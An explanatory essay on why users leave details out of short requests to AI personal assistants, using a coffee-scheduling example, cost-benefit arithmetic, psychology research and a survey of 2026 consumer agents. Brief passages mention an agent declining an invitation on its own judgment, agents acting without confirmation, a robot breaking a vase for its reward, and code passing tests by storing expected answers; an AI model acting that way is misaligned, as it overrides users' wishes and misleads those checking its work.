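# Specifying user intent in low-stakes personal assistant tasks

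## What an assistant must work out from a short request

A personal assistant, human or software, runs small errands for somebody else: arranging meetings, booking tables, ordering household goods. People usually hand these errands over in a single sentence. "Set up coffee with Dana next week" is a typical one. Its seven words name an activity, a person and a span of days, and whoever carries it out has to settle the rest:

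- Which Dana, if the address book holds two.
- Which day, and even which week. On a Sunday, "next week" may start tomorrow or in eight days.
- What hour. Coffee suggests midmorning or midafternoon, and few people mean 7 p.m.
- How long to block out in the calendar.
- Where, and therefore who travels. Halfway between the two offices is one answer; a café on Dana's own street is a more deferential one.
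- Whether to meet in person at all, since some people use "coffee" for a video call.
- Who proposes the times, and whether Dana gets one slot or a choice of several.
- Which existing appointments may give way. A gym session might, a dentist's appointment probably not.
- How to reach Dana, and in whose name to write.
- What to tell Dana about the purpose of the meeting, or about why Thursday is impossible.
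- Whether anyone else should come.
- Whether to reserve a table, and who pays.
- What to do if Dana does not answer.
- Whether to show the user the message before it goes out.

### Basic terms

The *request* is the words the user gives the assistant, here the seven above. The *intent* is the outcome she wants, including what she did not say. Suppose she wants half an hour with Dana, near Dana's office, before a budget meeting on Thursday at which the two of them need to agree, though almost none of this is in the request.

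The Thursday meeting creates a *constraint*, which rules options out. It rules out Friday because coffee after the meeting would be too late to be useful. The user may like Tuesday better than Wednesday but be content with either, and that ranking of acceptable options is a *preference*. If an assistant treats Tuesday as a constraint and Tuesday is full, it will report that no time is free, even though Wednesday would have been fine. If it treats the deadline as a preference, it may book the coffee for Friday, after the meeting.

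*Underspecification* means that a request leaves open details that matter to the user. If a user does not care which of two neighboring cafés she sits in, a request that does not name one has no gap there. So nobody can count the gaps in a request just by reading it. The same seven-word request might leave open three details that matter to someone who wants to catch up with an old colleague, and ten that matter to someone with a budget meeting on Thursday.

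*Mis-specification* means that the assistant acts on a goal that differs from the user's intent. This can happen because the user words the request wrongly, such as saying Tuesday but meaning Thursday, or because the assistant fills a gap wrongly. An underspecified request doesn't always lead to mis-specification, because the assistant may guess right or ask.

When no one specifies a detail, an assistant or app may fill it in with a preset value, called a *default*. Many calendar apps, for instance, make a new event thirty minutes or an hour long. Defaults help hide gaps in a request, because a coffee invitation with a default length looks as complete as one whose length somebody chose.

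Arranging the coffee is a *low-stakes task*, one in which a single error does little harm and the user can usually undo it. A wrong hour can be fixed with an apologetic message. Some errors can't be undone, even in a task like this. If the assistant tells Dana that the user has a free week because her project collapsed, no correction will make Dana forget it. Small errors also add up, so an assistant that botches every third invitation causes a lot of trouble even if each mistake is minor.

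### A request that comes with tests

By comparison, a programming request such as "Write a function that merges overlapping busy times in a calendar" can come with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the answers the requester expects. One test checks that 9:00–10:00 and 9:30–11:00 become 9:00–11:00. Another checks that an empty calendar gives an empty result. A third checks that 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00, which touch without overlapping, become one block from 9:00 to 11:00.

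The third test settles a point that was unclear, or arguably wrong, in the English sentence, before anyone writes code. A programmer or coding agent can run the suite as often as necessary and get a result in seconds without asking the requester. The closest equivalent for the coffee request is the user's reaction to the invitation, which Dana may already have received by then.

Still, the three tests don't cover an event that ends before it starts, or two events in different time zones. They also don't establish how long the function may take on ten years of entries, whether it should alter the list it receives or return a new one, or whether a colleague will be able to read the code later. A function could pass by storing the three expected answers and returning nonsense for every other input. And if the requester wrote down a wrong answer, a function that passes is wrong too. A test suite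 is best understood as a longer and more exact request that is reliable for the inputs its author thought of.

### Two readings of one claim

One hypothesis from this comparison is that everyday tasks expose more mis-specification than technical ones do, but the verb "expose" makes it ambiguous.

One explanation, the *gap reading*, is that everyday requests contain more gaps than software requests, because people write software requests with some care and attach tests but write only a quick line about coffee. Another, the *visibility reading*, is that the two kinds of request may contain equally many gaps, and assistants may fill them equally badly, but people notice the mistakes more often in everyday tasks because every user can judge the result. Anyone can see that a café is on the wrong side of town, whereas seeing that a function mishandles time zones takes training and usually an occasion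 on which it fails.

A little arithmetic keeps the two apart. Leaving aside slips of wording, the number of errors a user notices per request is

$$N = G \times e \times d$$

where $G$ is the number of open details that matter to the user, $e$ the share of them that the assistant fills wrongly, and $d$ the share of those wrong fills that the user notices. The gap reading is a statement about $G$. The visibility reading is a statement about $d$. Take invented numbers: all fourteen details above matter, and the assistant gets each one right 95% of the time. Then $G \times e$ is 0.7 wrong fills per request, and if the errors are independent the chance of a flawless invitation is $0.95^{14}$, a little under one half. Now let a programming request have the same fourteen gaps and the same error rate. If the user notices 90% of the wrong fills in the invitation and 30% of those in the code, she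 will find 0.63 errors per invitation and 0.21 per function. She would conclude that the assistant misreads her social life three times as often as her code, and she would be mistaken.

Both readings have problems. The number of gaps in a request depends on how finely one divides them ("place" can count as one detail, or as a town, a café and a table), and writing software involves many choices that the requester never learns of. A test suite also makes some programming errors more visible than any social blunder, because it reports them at once, even to people who could not have found them by reading the code. The visibility reading can therefore hold only for errors that the tests miss. The factor $e$ may also differ between the two kinds of task, in which case everyday requests could go wrong more often even if they had no more gaps and users were no better at noticing errors.

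If everyday requests have more gaps than programming requests, an assistant needs more information before it acts on them. If the gaps are only easier to see in everyday requests, then assistants make about as many wrong guesses in programming tasks, and programmers have not found them yet.

### Scheduling as a test case

Researchers have kept returning to meeting scheduling for more than thirty years. Nearly everyone does it, the result is a calendar entry that anyone can inspect, and at least one other person has to agree. In the early 1990s, Carnegie Mellon's CAP learned from its user's past meetings. At the end of that decade, Microsoft's LookOut read incoming email and offered to open the calendar. SRI International built PTIME in the 2000s. In the 2010s, users delegated scheduling to x.ai's Amy and Microsoft's Calendar.help by copying the assistant into an email thread. Google Duplex,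 which came later that decade, telephoned restaurants and hair salons.

### What consumer assistants do in late 2026

Assistants that can work with a user's schedule were once a research problem and are now a mass-market feature. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI all offer them, and most of these companies' assistants also make bookings or purchases.

Tasks in Gemini, the mode in which Google's assistant carries out errands, is among the most widely available tools of its kind. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced on November 17 that it was now free in six countries. It began in May as a paid feature called Gemini Spark (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*). Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for the Gemini app, illustrated it with an errand of his own, described in Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini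 Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). When the check-engine light came on in the family minivan, he asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships and book an early Friday service appointment. Gemini found them on Google Maps, called both at once, waited on hold, booked a time and put it in his calendar, all in under five minutes.

The example is impressive, but it is easier than the coffee with Dana. Woodward specified the day, the part of the day, the car and how to choose dealerships. Gemini mainly had to settle the exact hour, which it could check against his Google Calendar. Service desk staff do not mind which side proposes the time. Because a vendor chose the example to present its own product, it shows that Gemini can do such a task but not how often it fails.

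Woodward's second errand, buying a USB-C charger, left more details unspecified. Newsroom America reports that Gemini compared chargers, asked him about wattage and color, paid through Google Pay and found a discount code worth $10. Users can also set a hard spending cap beforehand. This cap, a constraint in the terms above, excludes the expensive chargers but doesn't help the assistant work out which of the others the user would like.

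Amazon's demonstrations rely more on what the assistant remembers. At the Japanese launch of Alexa+, the paid successor to the Alexa voice assistant, a presenter asked for a table for four at her favorite restaurant at 7 p.m. on November 20. Alexa+ named a sushi restaurant and said it would check for openings, according to the Japanese news report *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). The presenter had given the date, time and number of guests, so the assistant had to work out only the restaurant, which depended on her taste. A holiday request can leave out much more. Alexa+ can now book holidays through an outside partner, and in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*, Wilmot (2026) imagines the request as "Alexa, book me a 3-day stint in Benidorm please". This gives the destination and length of stay but not the dates, airport, hotel or budget, and booking the wrong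 flight costs much more than ordering the wrong coffee.

OpenAI's assistants, called dots, act without a request. OpenAI's launch post of September 29, *Introducing dots*, describes them as "always-on" agents. The Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that they connect to more than 4,000 apps and learn the user's preferences and way of thinking as they work together. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among the advertised uses. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus subscription worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples, including a dot that spots a clash in the shifts at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange them.

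A calendar entry seldom records whether an appointment is a constraint or only a preference, so an assistant must work this out before declining a conflicting invitation. The journalist Casey Newton's dot declined an invitation for him to appear on a radio show because it conflicted with his schedule, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Newton, an early tester, came away impressed, but a conflict alone does not settle the reply, since plenty of people would move a lunch to be on the radio.

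Meta and Apple offer similar assistants. Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8 and says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that it "proactively helps people meet their goals". Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that Muse sends emails, books travel, fills out forms and negotiates for the user. Apple released Siri AI as a beta on September 14, and according to Gizmodo, users can give it access to their calendar and email so that it can complete tasks for them. In web search, Google's AI Mode has been able since July to add calendar events and take the user's schedule into account when it answers, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Brings Calendar To Personal Intelligence In AI Mode*.

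Users report saving time and money, at least on chores with a clear end point. Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco, told CBS News for *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that an agent called Fo had booked an appointment with her electric company, which saved her about 40 minutes and several phone calls. Fo also recovered $250 by sending back online purchases she would otherwise have kept.

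Other parties can stop an errand no matter how well the assistant understands it. Gemini tells the businesses it phones that it is an AI, and they can opt out of such calls. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that these calls are available in all but five US states. Steele notes that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site. United Airlines also restricts outside agents.

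Companies differ on when the user must approve an action, and sometimes one company's products differ too. Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini*, a page for phone buyers, promises that Gemini never spends money or completes a booking until the user has reviewed the details and tapped to confirm. The related Gemini Agent may ask for more details before it draws up a plan, and the user then confirms or declines each task, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* is less strict, stating that only "some tasks" may need confirmation and warning that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes OpenAI's Wallet feature, which completes purchases with the user's approval, and a new activity view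 that lets people watch, stop or redirect what their dots are doing.

In Gemini Tasks, the approvals that Steele describes apply when the assistant is about to give out payment details or private account information. They suit the charger request well, but they don't cover a message that offers Dana the wrong café or tells her too much about why Thursday is impossible.

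## Why people leave details out of small requests

The user could prevent both mistakes by typing one more line: "somewhere near Dana's office, and don't say why Thursday is out". Most people wouldn't bother, and for an errand this small they are often right not to.

### When a detail is worth stating

Let $q$ be the chance that the assistant fills an unstated detail wrongly (the error share $e$ from the previous section, taken for one detail at a time). Let $L$ be the user's loss if it does, and $c$ her cost of stating the detail. Assume for simplicity that the assistant always gets a stated detail right. Then she gains by stating it only if

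$$qL > c$$

$L$ covers the consequences of the error for her, such as an apologetic message, a second booking or a longer walk. $c$ includes the time she spends typing and the effort of noticing that the detail is open and deciding what she wants. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) describes this reflection on one's own goals as mentally demanding, and adds that a single text box encourages people to skip it and send one-shot requests.

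In this example, which uses invented figures, the coffee request leaves open eight details that matter to the user, the assistant gets each one wrong a tenth of the time, and stating a detail takes five seconds. The table compares an error that takes thirty seconds to fix with one that takes two hours.

| | $L$ = 30 seconds | $L$ = 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from omitting one detail | 3 seconds | 12 minutes |
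| Expected loss from omitting all eight | 24 seconds | 96 minutes |
| Cost of stating all eight | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Chance of at least one error if she omits all eight | 57% | 57% |

If each error takes thirty seconds to fix, she should state none of the eight details. If the assistant has a 90% chance of getting each detail right and the errors are independent, it gets all eight right only $0.9^8$, or 43%, of the time. More than half of her invitations will contain an error, but she is still right to keep her requests short, because fixing the errors takes less time on average than stating the details.

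At these values of $q$ and $c$, stating a detail saves time on average once an error wastes more than fifty seconds. If an error wasted two hours, stating the detail would save time even if it took eleven minutes. People commissioning software or a kitchen are in roughly this situation, and they write specifications.

Details differ in both $q$ and $L$, which explains why the request includes some and omits others. Without "Dana", the assistant would almost certainly invite the wrong person, but it could reasonably guess that a coffee lasts half an hour. How much a detail matters also depends on the user's purpose. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) give the example of a picture of a family at breakfast, where the wood of the table hardly matters unless the picture is for a furniture catalog. They compare a complete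 description to Borges's map, which grew as large as the empire it depicted, and argue that people go wrong partly by omitting the wrong details.

Researchers who build tests for AI agents use almost the same formula. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted information from work and coding tasks, ranking possible deletions by how critical each detail was multiplied by how hard it was to guess. It made 233 shortened versions of one set of office tasks, and agents reliably succeeded at only 15 of them. Because the deletions favored details that mattered, this result is weak evidence about coffee invitations, but it does show how agents perform when the missing details are both critical and hard to guess.

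### What a listener does with a short request

The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated brevity as part of cooperation. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the current purpose requires and no more. He wrote that if he needs four screws while mending a car, he expects his helper to hand him four, "rather than two or six".

Grice had doubts about the second half, since extra information might merely waste time. But he also saw that extra information could mislead, because a listener may suppose that the speaker had a reason for including it. If a user asks for coffee with Dana "at a table by the window", a sensible assistant will conclude that the window matters. It may then treat a mild preference as a constraint and pass over a café that would suit both people better. $c$ should include that risk as well as the effort of typing.

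Language models can also follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt contains more of them. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that adding requirements lowered performance by as much as 19%. They tested models of the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may do better.

Grice does not say how much information a purpose "requires". The inequality gives one answer, but it assumes the request is the user's only chance to speak, which isn't true of conversation between people. The psychologists Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that speaker and listener try to minimize their combined work, from the first attempt at a description until both accept it. They called this the principle of least collaborative effort. A speaker may knowingly start with an inadequate phrase if the listener can help fix it with little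 effort.

In one experiment, two students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same twelve cards showing abstract figures. One student, the director, described the order of the cards so that the other, the matcher, could arrange the second set in the same order. Eight pairs did this six times. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and by the last round needed only "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. The pairs' error rate was 2%.

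In the first round, the matchers asked the director to expand on his description for 36% of the placements, and for 37% they added something and asked him to confirm it. By the sixth round, these shares had fallen to 3% and 2%. The director could use short phrases by the end because of this earlier checking. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite a 1964 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could reply.

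Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give three reasons why speakers don't perfect their first phrase: they are short of time, a complex description is easier to understand in installments, and they often don't know what the listener will accept. The third reason is common with assistants. For example, a user who isn't sure whether her assistant remembers her favorite café can write "the usual place" and see what it suggests.

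This works well if the assistant proposes an action and checks before taking it. Correcting a wrong guess then takes one question and one answer, so $L$ is a few seconds and a short request is reasonable. If the assistant sends Dana the invitation straight away, the request is just as short but $L$ is larger. A later section covers how an assistant should choose between acting and asking.

### Incomplete contracts

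Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what each party must do and receive in every possible circumstance, but in practice nobody can write one. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply this literature to the instructions people give machines. They point out that even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

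Some of the reasons they list fit the inequality closely. Thinking through unlikely circumstances and drafting terms for them takes effort, so the parties stop when the effort outweighs the benefit. Other reasons don't fit it. People fail to imagine some circumstances and can't describe others unambiguously, which the next section covers. Parties may also leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later. If the user doesn't yet know whether her budget meeting will move, she has no deadline to state, even though typing one would take little effort.

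Contracts still work, because the written terms are only part of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from AI safety research, in which a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person paid per box would walk around the vase, because she knows that her employer would object and that she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Courts and customs supply an *implied term* that neither party wrote down.

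Giving the machine a list of such terms isn't enough, because which terms apply depends on the situation. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's variations on the example, if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody minds if the vase breaks. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods, they may mind very much. The worker has to predict what the people around her would condemn on this occasion. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard learning a community's norms as a different research problem from learning one person's preferences.

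They wrote with reward-trained robots in mind, but today's assistants have learned many ordinary norms from text. Yang and colleagues offer a rough measure of how well models fill in what a prompt leaves out. They wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising on trips and describing products) and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, which vary little between users, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveler about the weather.

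An assistant can be expected to know not to propose coffee at 3 a.m., but it may not know that the user and Dana had an argument on Monday. Psychologists call the knowledge that two people share, and know they share, their *common ground*. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, describe how people update it moment by moment as they talk. In one of their examples, a man mentions "my dogs", and he and his listener have to establish that he means his feet. A human assistant who works near the user picks up much of this common ground without being told. Software has only what the user has typed or connected to it. It also misses the frown that would prompt a colleague to stop and check, and it doesn't face the social consequences of a mistake.

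### Misjudging the odds

A user has to estimate $q$ to apply the inequality, even roughly. Experiments on the *illusion of transparency*, the tendency to think one's meaning is more obvious than it is, suggest that her estimate will be too low.

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked people to say ambiguous sentences so as to convey one particular meaning, then to estimate whether the listener had understood. Speakers consistently overestimated their success. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, even speakers who had been warned that the sentences were ambiguous believed their intonation had made the meaning clear. The usual explanation, that people who know what they mean cannot easily imagine not knowing it, can't fully account for this, because overhearers who were told the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate the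 listener's understanding.

In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau, Geipel and colleagues measured how well people judge whether they have been understood. In 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, one person said twelve ambiguous phrases and the other chose among four possible meanings for each. "What have you been up to?" might express suspicion of an affair, or annoyance at someone who is half an hour late. Speakers thought listeners had understood 70% of the time, and listeners thought they had understood 85% of the time. Listeners actually chose the right meaning 44% of the time, when guessing would have produced 25%. Speakers' confidence was barely related to their accuracy, so it gave them little help in spotting which phrases needed more detail.

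These speakers believed that $q$ was 0.30 when it was 0.56. Suppose the coffee user underestimates $q$ in the same proportion, so that the rate she thinks is 0.1 is really about 0.19. The chance of at least one error then rises from 57% to about 81%, and she loses an average of 5.6 seconds per omitted detail instead of 3. Stating a detail takes five seconds, so this fairly ordinary degree of overconfidence makes it a mistake to leave out details that would have been sensible to omit at the rate she assumed.

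The comparison is loose because Lau and colleagues chose phrases for their ambiguity and studied words that people said rather than details they left out. They also allowed no feedback, so they apply their results with confidence only to one-way messages such as emails and texts. A request to an assistant that acts without replying is much like a text message, but if the assistant replies first, the user has a chance to notice a misunderstanding.

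Familiarity seems to make the overconfidence worse. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) ran a similar game with 24 married couples, in which each speaker addressed a spouse and two strangers. Speakers expected their spouses to understand them better than the strangers did, but the spouses were not reliably more accurate, even though the couples had been married for an average of 14 years. With so few couples, the experiment could have missed a small advantage. Listeners show a related pattern. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of Spanish more than their understanding of a distant Chinese dialect. None of these experiments involved talking to software, but if the effect carries over, a user may say less than she should to an assistant that remembers her birthday and favorite café.

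People may bring expectations from human conversation to AI assistants. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which people without technical training did so with language models, and in which participants overestimated what AI agents could do. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* argues that fluent replies lead users to assume the model can work out their missing goals.

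*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on incomplete phone tasks for an invented user. The best agent got 76.3% of the details right when the user's history settled them and 51.3% when only the user could supply them, so $q$ was about 0.24 and 0.49. If each error loses the user thirty seconds, the expected losses are 7 and 15 seconds, and the coffee user should type the missing detail. Ning and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by choosing values that differed from an app's defaults where they could, so agents may well do better on ordinary errands. Still, the 0.1 in the illustration seems too low for current agents.

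### Small errors, many times over

People send more than one request, but repetition alone doesn't change the result of the calculation, because both sides of the inequality grow together. On the original figures, a user with five such errands a day would encounter four errors a day. Over 250 working days, those errors would take up a little more than eight hours of her time, while stating every detail would take nearly fourteen.

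Repetition matters once the errors affect how she behaves. Omitting the eight details saves her sixteen seconds per errand, but that saving is gone if a run of bad invitations leads her to spend twenty seconds checking each new one. She may also stop delegating altogether and lose all the benefit of the assistant.

Omitting details can waste other people's time too. If Dana also loses thirty seconds whenever the assistant fills in a detail wrongly, she and the user together lose an average of six seconds for every detail the user omits, while stating it would have taken the user five. But the user loses only three of those six seconds herself, so she still saves time by leaving the detail out.

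A detail that never changes needs stating only once, provided the assistant remembers it. If "my coffees last half an hour" applies to every future invitation, the user makes up the five seconds it takes to say so within two errands. But many preferences change with the occasion.

### What users leave out

There is little direct evidence about errands, and the nearest recent study concerns research questions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent, and selected those in which the researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 such cases, the new version added information that the first lacked. Of these 176 first versions, 45% lacked scope, such as a time period or place, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, with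 some lacking more than one.

Wen and colleagues looked only at questions that somebody had reworded, so their findings cannot show how often people omit details in the first place. The rewording itself seems to reflect the principle of least collaborative effort, in which people make a quick first attempt and repair it once they see the answer. The missing terms are harder to explain as a way to save effort, because a junior researcher may not know the technical term until the first answer supplies it.

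For *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), Choi, Son and colleagues took 653 everyday questions with pictures from Korean online forums and rewrote each one to spell out what the asker had left implicit. For example, "How do I remove this?" became a question about the metal fitting left on a ceiling after a hook is detached. The rewriting raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%. Giving GPT-5 web search on the original questions helped less than rewriting them.

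These gains probably overstate how much the omissions hurt the models' answers. Choi and colleagues had discarded questions that strong models answered easily, and their rewrites also described the contents of the pictures, which would help a model that is poor at interpreting images. The askers were also writing to other people and may have relied on a human reader's background knowledge. But the smaller model gained more, as one would expect if $q$ falls as models improve, and this difference implies that the right length for a request depends on who receives it.

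Yang and colleagues expect missing details to cause less trouble for ordinary users than for software developers, because a one-off request needs only one satisfactory answer. This is reasonable for a chatbot's reply, which the user can easily reject and request again. It applies less well to an invitation to Dana, who sees the first attempt.

People may also include more detail if someone tells them which details matter. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports average gains of 15 to 82% on its benchmarks when prompts followed guidelines listing what to include for each kind of task. Little of the performance lost to omissions could be recovered without the user's own knowledge. A checklist for coffee invitations would remind the user to name a deadline, but she would still have to read it, and even that may take too long to be worthwhile for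 a thirty-second error.

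## What people know about their routines but cannot say

A checklist can only collect what the user can write down. She can quickly name her deadline, but she may not be able to explain how she decides who should travel to whom, even though she has been deciding it for twenty years without complaints.

### Knowing more than one can tell

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, or cannot state. The chemist and philosopher Polanyi described it in his best-known sentence, "we can know more than we can tell", from *The Tacit Dimension*. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he knew how to ride a bicycle but could not say how he kept his balance, and that the same was true of swimming.

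Polanyi's explanation is that people can describe what they attend to, but are unsure or entirely ignorant of what they rely on while attending to something else. A cyclist, for example, attends to the road while relying on many small movements of her body and the handlebars. Concentrating on such details doesn't help much, because in Polanyi's view a detail loses its meaning once it has a person's whole attention.

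A user reads a draft invitation, "Dana, I need thirty minutes before Thursday", and notices that it is curt. Her impression comes from the missing greeting, the word "need" and perhaps the exact number of minutes, but she was attending to the tone, not to these details. If the assistant asks what is wrong, she may say only that it sounds a bit off, even though she could rewrite it well.

### Which details a question can reach

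In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Collins (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort, but it stays unsaid because of how they deal with one another. Sometimes they don't know how to put it into words, according to the blog Commoncog's summary of Collins, and sometimes they would rather not. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't explain. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people draw on it by living there, as they do with the rules of their language. Cycling takes somatic knowledge to keep one's balance and collective knowledge to get through traffic.

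Taber (2013) writes in *Personal or Collective Knowledge* that Collins regards individuals as parasites on what their society knows. If so, the user has only part of the relevant knowledge, and it can change without her. For example, calling an acquaintance without warning was ordinary in 1990, but many people now find it intrusive.

The coffee request involves little somatic knowledge, because the assistant doesn't have to walk to the café or hold the cup. The table sorts the fourteen open details between the other two kinds of knowledge, but only roughly, because many draw on both.

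| Open details | Kind of knowledge | What a question can get |
|---|---|---|
| Which Dana; which day; in person or by video; who else should come; whether to show the user the message first | Relational | The answer, in a few words |
| What hour; how long | Relational, often a habit she has never noticed | An answer for this coffee, and a less dependable general rule |
| Which appointments may give way | Relational for each appointment, collective for what counts as a good excuse | An answer for one appointment at a time |
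| How to reach Dana, and in whose name | Relational for the channel, collective for the name | The channel, and a choice between two versions of the message |
| Where, and who travels; who proposes the times; whether to reserve, and who pays | Mostly collective | A choice between proposals, but seldom the rule behind it |
| What to tell Dana | Relational for the facts, collective for what would sound rude or give them away | The facts to keep back, but not every phrase that hints at them |
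| What to do if Dana does not answer | Mostly collective | A number of days, but not when a reminder becomes pushy |

Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls the relational kind the key to separating the three kinds. In the coffee request, relational knowledge is the part a well-chosen question can recover. Asking "What is the latest time that would still be useful?" brings out the Thursday budget meeting in one exchange.

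Collective details need a different sort of question. The user can't state a rule about who travels, but if the assistant offers her a café on Dana's street and another halfway between the offices, she will probably pick one at once, using what she knows without having to describe it. Her answer settles only this coffee, though, because the assistant can't tell from a single choice whether she was deferring to Dana's seniority, returning a favor or avoiding the rain.

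### An expertise nearly everyone has

People sometimes say that everyone is an expert at scheduling. *Rethinking Expertise* (Collins and Evans, 2007) has a more exact term for this, *ubiquitous expertise*, which nearly every member of a society acquires by living in it. The book classifies kinds of expertise by the tacit knowledge behind them and distinguishes ubiquitous expertise from specialists' skills. The National Association of Scholars' review of the book gives fluency in one's native language as an example.

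People learn scheduling much as they learn a native language, through use. Nearly every adult arranges meetings, and most do it without giving offense. Few have had to teach another adult how, so they have rarely needed to put what they do into words. There is also no standard manual. Etiquette books cover weddings and formal dinners, but they are less help in deciding whether to suggest another café to a colleague who hasn't responded to the first suggestion.

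English speakers say "a lovely little café" and notice that "a little lovely café" sounds odd, but most couldn't state the rule. Grammarians have worked out much of it, so it can be put into words, but an ordinary speaker is the wrong person to ask. The same may be true of the user's rules about coffee. A language model may have learned the general conventions from text, as it learned word order, but not how this user applies them to Dana.

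The rules a user can state may be less useful than they look. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the classification of expertise, points out that knowing how the bishop moves doesn't make someone a chess player. "Half an hour, in the afternoon, near the other person's office" is correct but limited in much the same way.

A user may know their routine well enough to reject an invitation at a glance, yet be unable to write the instruction to the assistant that would have prevented it.

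### The reasons people give for their choices

If a user cannot state a rule, an assistant might ask her to explain a choice and derive the rule from her explanation. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that such explanations are often wrong.

In one study, 52 passersby judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered, and many gave him a worried look.

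In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Eight of the pairs were meant to cue particular answers, such as Tide, and on average they doubled the frequency of those answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

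Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a decision judge what would plausibly lead somebody to it, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having participants read a long file on a woman applying to work as a crisis counselor. They varied five facts about her, including whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants then rated her and estimated how much each fact had swayed them.

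These estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects for ratings of her intelligence, where 1 is perfect agreement, but −0.31 for ratings of how much they liked her. Other people, who had seen only one-line descriptions of the facts and not the file, predicted the effects about as well for intelligence and about as badly for liking. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people learn from their culture a clear theory of what bears on intelligence, but a much vaguer one of what makes a person likable.

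Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Critics have reanalyzed the job-applicant data with other statistical tests and found signs that the participants had some access to what had influenced them. The errors were all about causes, and none of the shoppers was mistaken about which stockings she had picked.

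For an assistant, this makes a user's choice better evidence of her preferences than the reason she gives for it. Suppose she picks a café because it is quiet, but says she likes the coffee. If the assistant saves "wants good coffee" as a preference, it may send her to a loud café with excellent coffee next time. Her explanations are probably more reliable when they involve factors whose effects everybody knows, such as price or distance. Even her choices need careful interpretation, because if position can affect which stockings people choose, the order in which an assistant lists three time slots may affect which one she takes.

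### When people's reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the reliability of a report depends on what the person was attending to and when they are asked. People can report what is in their attention now, and often what was there a moment ago. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head will at some point have 315, the product of 7 and 45, in mind and can report it. Someone adding 3 and 4 gets 7 with no intermediate step to report. With practice, more and more tasks become like the addition. Ericsson and Simon compare this change to compiling a computer program, which then runs faster but no longer exposes its intermediate results.

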